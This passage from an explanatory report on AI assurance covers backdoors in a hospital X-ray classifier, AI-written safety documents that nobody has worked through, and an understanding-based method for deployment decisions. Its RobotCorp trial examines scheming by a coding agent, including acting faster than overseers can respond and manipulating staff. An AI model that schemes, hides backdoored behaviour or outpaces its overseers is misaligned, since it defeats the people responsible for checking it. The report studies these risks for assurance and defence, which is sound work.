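The hospital could repair most of this damage itself by testing the exact file it received on X-rays taken after delivery. It still couldn't rule out a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are infeasible to find by testing. The hospital might accept that risk as long as radiologists read every X-ray within a day, because a backdoor could then delay a diagnosis but not prevent it. It should reconsider if it lets the classifier clear patients without a radiologist.

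### Who needs to understand what

Preece and colleagues observe that developers mainly want explanations to help them test and debug a system, while users want them to help decide whether to act on an output. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for safety-critical systems, adds that developers generally need to understand the whole model and users need to understand individual decisions. In the X-ray example, the people involved might divide the work as follows.

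| Person | What they need to understand |
|---|---|
| Developer | What the classifier relies on, and how training could have caused its errors |
| Tester | What counts as a correct answer, and which cases the tests leave out |
| Auditor | Whether the evidence is genuine and supports the claims |
| Medical director who signs the decision | What the hospital is claiming, what could make it false, and who would be harmed |
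| Radiologist | What a place at the front of the queue means, and when the classifier is unreliable |

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish explanations that describe only how a model used its inputs from those that also describe how training produced the model. In their example, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which features misled it and what in its training caused the mistake, because the cause could suggest where else it will go wrong. Sheh and Monteath found that researchers had largely neglected explanations of training. Their distinction supports treating a model's genesis in training as part of explainability.

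They also argue that accident investigators and compliance officers need explanations drawn from the system's actual decision process, whereas someone puzzled by a service robot may be content with a plausible account made up afterwards. That is reasonable when the robot has only taken the long way round a building, but a plausible, false account could do much more harm when a radiologist is deciding how to treat a patient.

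According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), explanations could give a certifying authority confidence in a system, but engineers lacked concrete methods for showing that an explanation was correct.

### Documents that nobody understands

A well-written safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. Language models have made it weaker evidence. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that AI tools can produce assurance documents that look coherent even though nobody has worked through the reasoning.

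In the X-ray example, a language model might write a paragraph that cites the month of timing records as evidence that radiologists always read X-rays within 24 hours. The paragraph could be clear, consistent with the rest of the case and correctly referenced, and nobody might notice that the records came from July, when the hospital is quiet.

Reviewers may not realise how little they have understood. Psychologists have found that people often think they know how something works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield suggests making reviewers give such an explanation, and checking whether they can still defend the case without AI assistance. He also recommends showing them plausible but flawed AI output to see whether they spot the flaw.

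The worry is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured how often the problem occurs in safety cases. Bloomfield acknowledges that the evidence he cites for "epistemic debt", in which a team's output grows faster than its understanding, comes from computer programming. Automation could also help reviewers, for instance by finding evidence that isn't linked to any claim.

### Four things a decision-maker should understand

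In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues turned these ideas into a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. They argue that the person responsible needs to understand four things, which they call objects of understanding.

| Object of understanding | What the medical director would need to know |
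|---|---|
| Safety justification | Why the evidence supports the hospital's claims |
| System in context | How the classifier, the queue, the machines and the staff affect one another |
| Decision in its frame | What the decision is for, and what happens if it is wrong |
| Choice of frame | Why the hospital is considering a classifier rather than, say, hiring another radiologist |

A director could understand everything about the classifier and still be answering the wrong question if another radiologist would help patients more than the classifier would. Barrett and colleagues therefore treat the choice of frame as a condition on the other three.

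Their method produces two documents. The Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is enough for the decision. It builds on an assurance case. The team checks that the argument is consistent, withstands objections and is supported by real evidence, and that nobody made it consistent by leaving out awkward facts. They also compare the case with outside sources and explain any surprising differences.

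Another check concerns what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". These are simplifications that people know are untrue but that are true enough for the purpose and make something important easier to see. For example, physicists may ignore friction when they calculate how an object slides down a slope.

The hospital's accuracy calculation also makes a simplification by treating the 400 pneumonia cases as independent random draws from next year's patients. This isn't strictly true, because a few patients appear twice and next winter's infections may differ from last winter's. The simplification may be accurate enough if repeats are rare and the hospital keeps checking new cases, but it would be badly misleading if the 400 X-rays came from only 40 patients.

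### The Personal Understanding Statement

The second document is the Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision and gives evidence for this. Barrett and colleagues list five capabilities that the person should demonstrate for each of the four objects. For the X-ray classifier's safety justification, suitable tests might be these:

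| Capability | Possible test for the medical director |
|---|---|
| Reason | Show why the accuracy claim depends on where the test X-rays came from |
| Explain | Describe the case without notes to a nurse, who then repeats it correctly |
| Predict | Write down which claims a new X-ray machine would weaken, before seeing an expert's answer |
| Challenge | Find an error that an expert has planted in the case |
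| Revise | Work out what would have to change before the classifier could clear patients on its own |

Nobody has to understand every part directly. The director may rely on a statistician's calculation, for example, but has to know what it contributes and justify trusting the statistician. In the statement, the director also lists what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. If it does, the director must learn it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide. The director also records any unease, however vague, as a reason to look for something the team has missed.

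Barrett and colleagues insist that a sound decision requires understanding the decision and its justification, but this need not include understanding how a neural network computes its answers. In one of their trials, the decision-maker recorded that they understood only the role of an AI model's internal architecture, and judged that this gap didn't matter because the decision depended only on the model's results.

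### What the two trials showed

Barrett and colleagues first applied the method to a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. The company wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. A team of four, supported by a research leader and the method's developer, spent 12 weeks playing experts and decision-makers. They focused on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its users don't share.

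The team started from a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. That case applied to use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean a loss of more than $1 billion, but RobotCorp could not accept a loss above $10 million or a single death.

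RobotCorp therefore needed a case of its own, with extra checks on the code and physical limits on the robots. The overall claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team allowed half of this risk, 1 in 20,000, for harm caused by malicious people and split the rest between mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each.

They listed 18 defeaters, including that the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond. They also examined four simplifications taken from Google DeepMind's case, such as treating an AI's ability to hide its actions as equivalent to a person's. None was true enough to count as a felicitous falsehood. Comparing the case with official guidance on dishonest employees revealed further gaps, such as the team not having considered that the agent might manipulate RobotCorp's staff.

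These problems changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the controls and evidence that a later deployment would need. Barrett and colleagues consider their main finding to be that the method improved the system and the decision as well as documenting them.

Their second trial used the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe. The team could sketch an Understanding Basis, although most of the evidence was theoretical or drawn from analogies because no such system exists. They didn't have time to write a Personal Understanding Statement. The trial shows that the format can accommodate a very uncertain argument, but not whether the argument is right.

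The team devised tests of decision-makers' understanding for the RobotCorp case, but nobody took them, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish people who understand a case from people who have memorised it, or whether those who pass make better decisions. According to the paper's summary, there are tests for all five capabilities and all four objects, but an appendix lists the "revise" test for the safety justification as not yet developed.

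Writing the statements was still useful. One team member admitted not understanding how the team had derived the figure of 1 in 10,000, although the decision depended on it. The reason, as the list of defeaters shows, is that the team had never derived it.

The trials are encouraging but weak evidence for the method. Its developers helped to run them, the company was imaginary, and no other team reviewed the same case in the ordinary way for comparison. A large organisation would also face a problem that a team of four does not, because its chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that this chain of trust is justified.

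### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical X-ray classifier generally counts as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

| Part of the AI Act | What it requires for high-risk systems | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | Technical documents that demonstrate compliance, including how developers designed and trained the system and where the data came from | Documentation |
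| Article 13 | Enough transparency and instructions for users to interpret outputs and use the system appropriately | Documentation and users' understanding |
| Article 14 | Human overseers who can understand the system's abilities and limits, and can override or stop it | Overseers' understanding |
| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance |

The Act thus requires extensive records of how a system was developed, but it doesn't require anyone to understand how a neural network computes its answers. An overseer can know an important limit of a classifier, such as that it performs badly on images from one make of machine, without knowing the cause.

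Most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Articles 13 and 14 did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date covers AI-enabled medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*.

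Some transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. These duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI or labelling AI-generated content, are separate from Article 13.

The amended law also generally requires a firm to disclose its AI system's known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing, if another company turns that system into a high-risk one. The firm is exempt if it clearly stated that its system should not be changed in this way. Employers must support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the law expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level, so a hospital would not have to test its medical director as Barrett and colleagues propose.

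Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. This criticism has some force because, by October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others. The rules for medical devices may also change again, as the European Commission (2025) has proposed revising them, along with the AI Act's list of product laws.

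International standards on testing and explainability are less demanding. The explainability specification from ISO/IEC (2025) describes methods and gives guidance on when each is suitable, but it doesn't specify how well a system's makers or users must understand it. ISO/IEC's 2020 guidelines on testing AI-based systems, TR 29119-11, are a technical report, so they inform testers without imposing requirements. Neither document is legally binding in itself, though a hospital could require a supplier to follow them as part of its contract.
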